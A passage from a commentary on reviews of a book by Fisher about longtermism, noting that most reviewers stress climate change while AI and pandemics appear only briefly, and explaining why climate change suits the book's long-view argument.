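Most of the other reviewers who mention particular dangers choose climate change, as Meduna does. She mentions AI only in discussing longtermism's "techno-utopian branch", which she associates with Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley billionaires, and which critics fear could lead to an elitist future dominated by AI. Clover, by contrast, presents AI as a danger that long-term thinking might reduce.

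None of the reviews on Goodreads mentions AI, but one author who recommends the book on Shepherd says that Fisher shows the urgency of longtermism for dealing with global warming, AI and genetic engineering. One Goodreads reader, writing in Chinese, mentions climate and viruses, and suggests using the astronomical number of people who may one day live as a longtermist argument for leaving them a better environment.

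The book has this emphasis too. Of the four gloomy predictions about 2100 that Fisher gives as typical of the news, two are environmental, and the one about automation concerns jobs rather than survival. 80,000 Hours has different priorities, which include pandemics, an AI disaster and nuclear war as well as *extreme* climate change.

Climate change also suits Fisher's way of thinking better. The damage builds up over generations, and people can easily picture a grandchild inheriting it. An engineered pandemic or an AI disaster could kill people alive today, so the case for preventing one doesn't depend on taking the long view.
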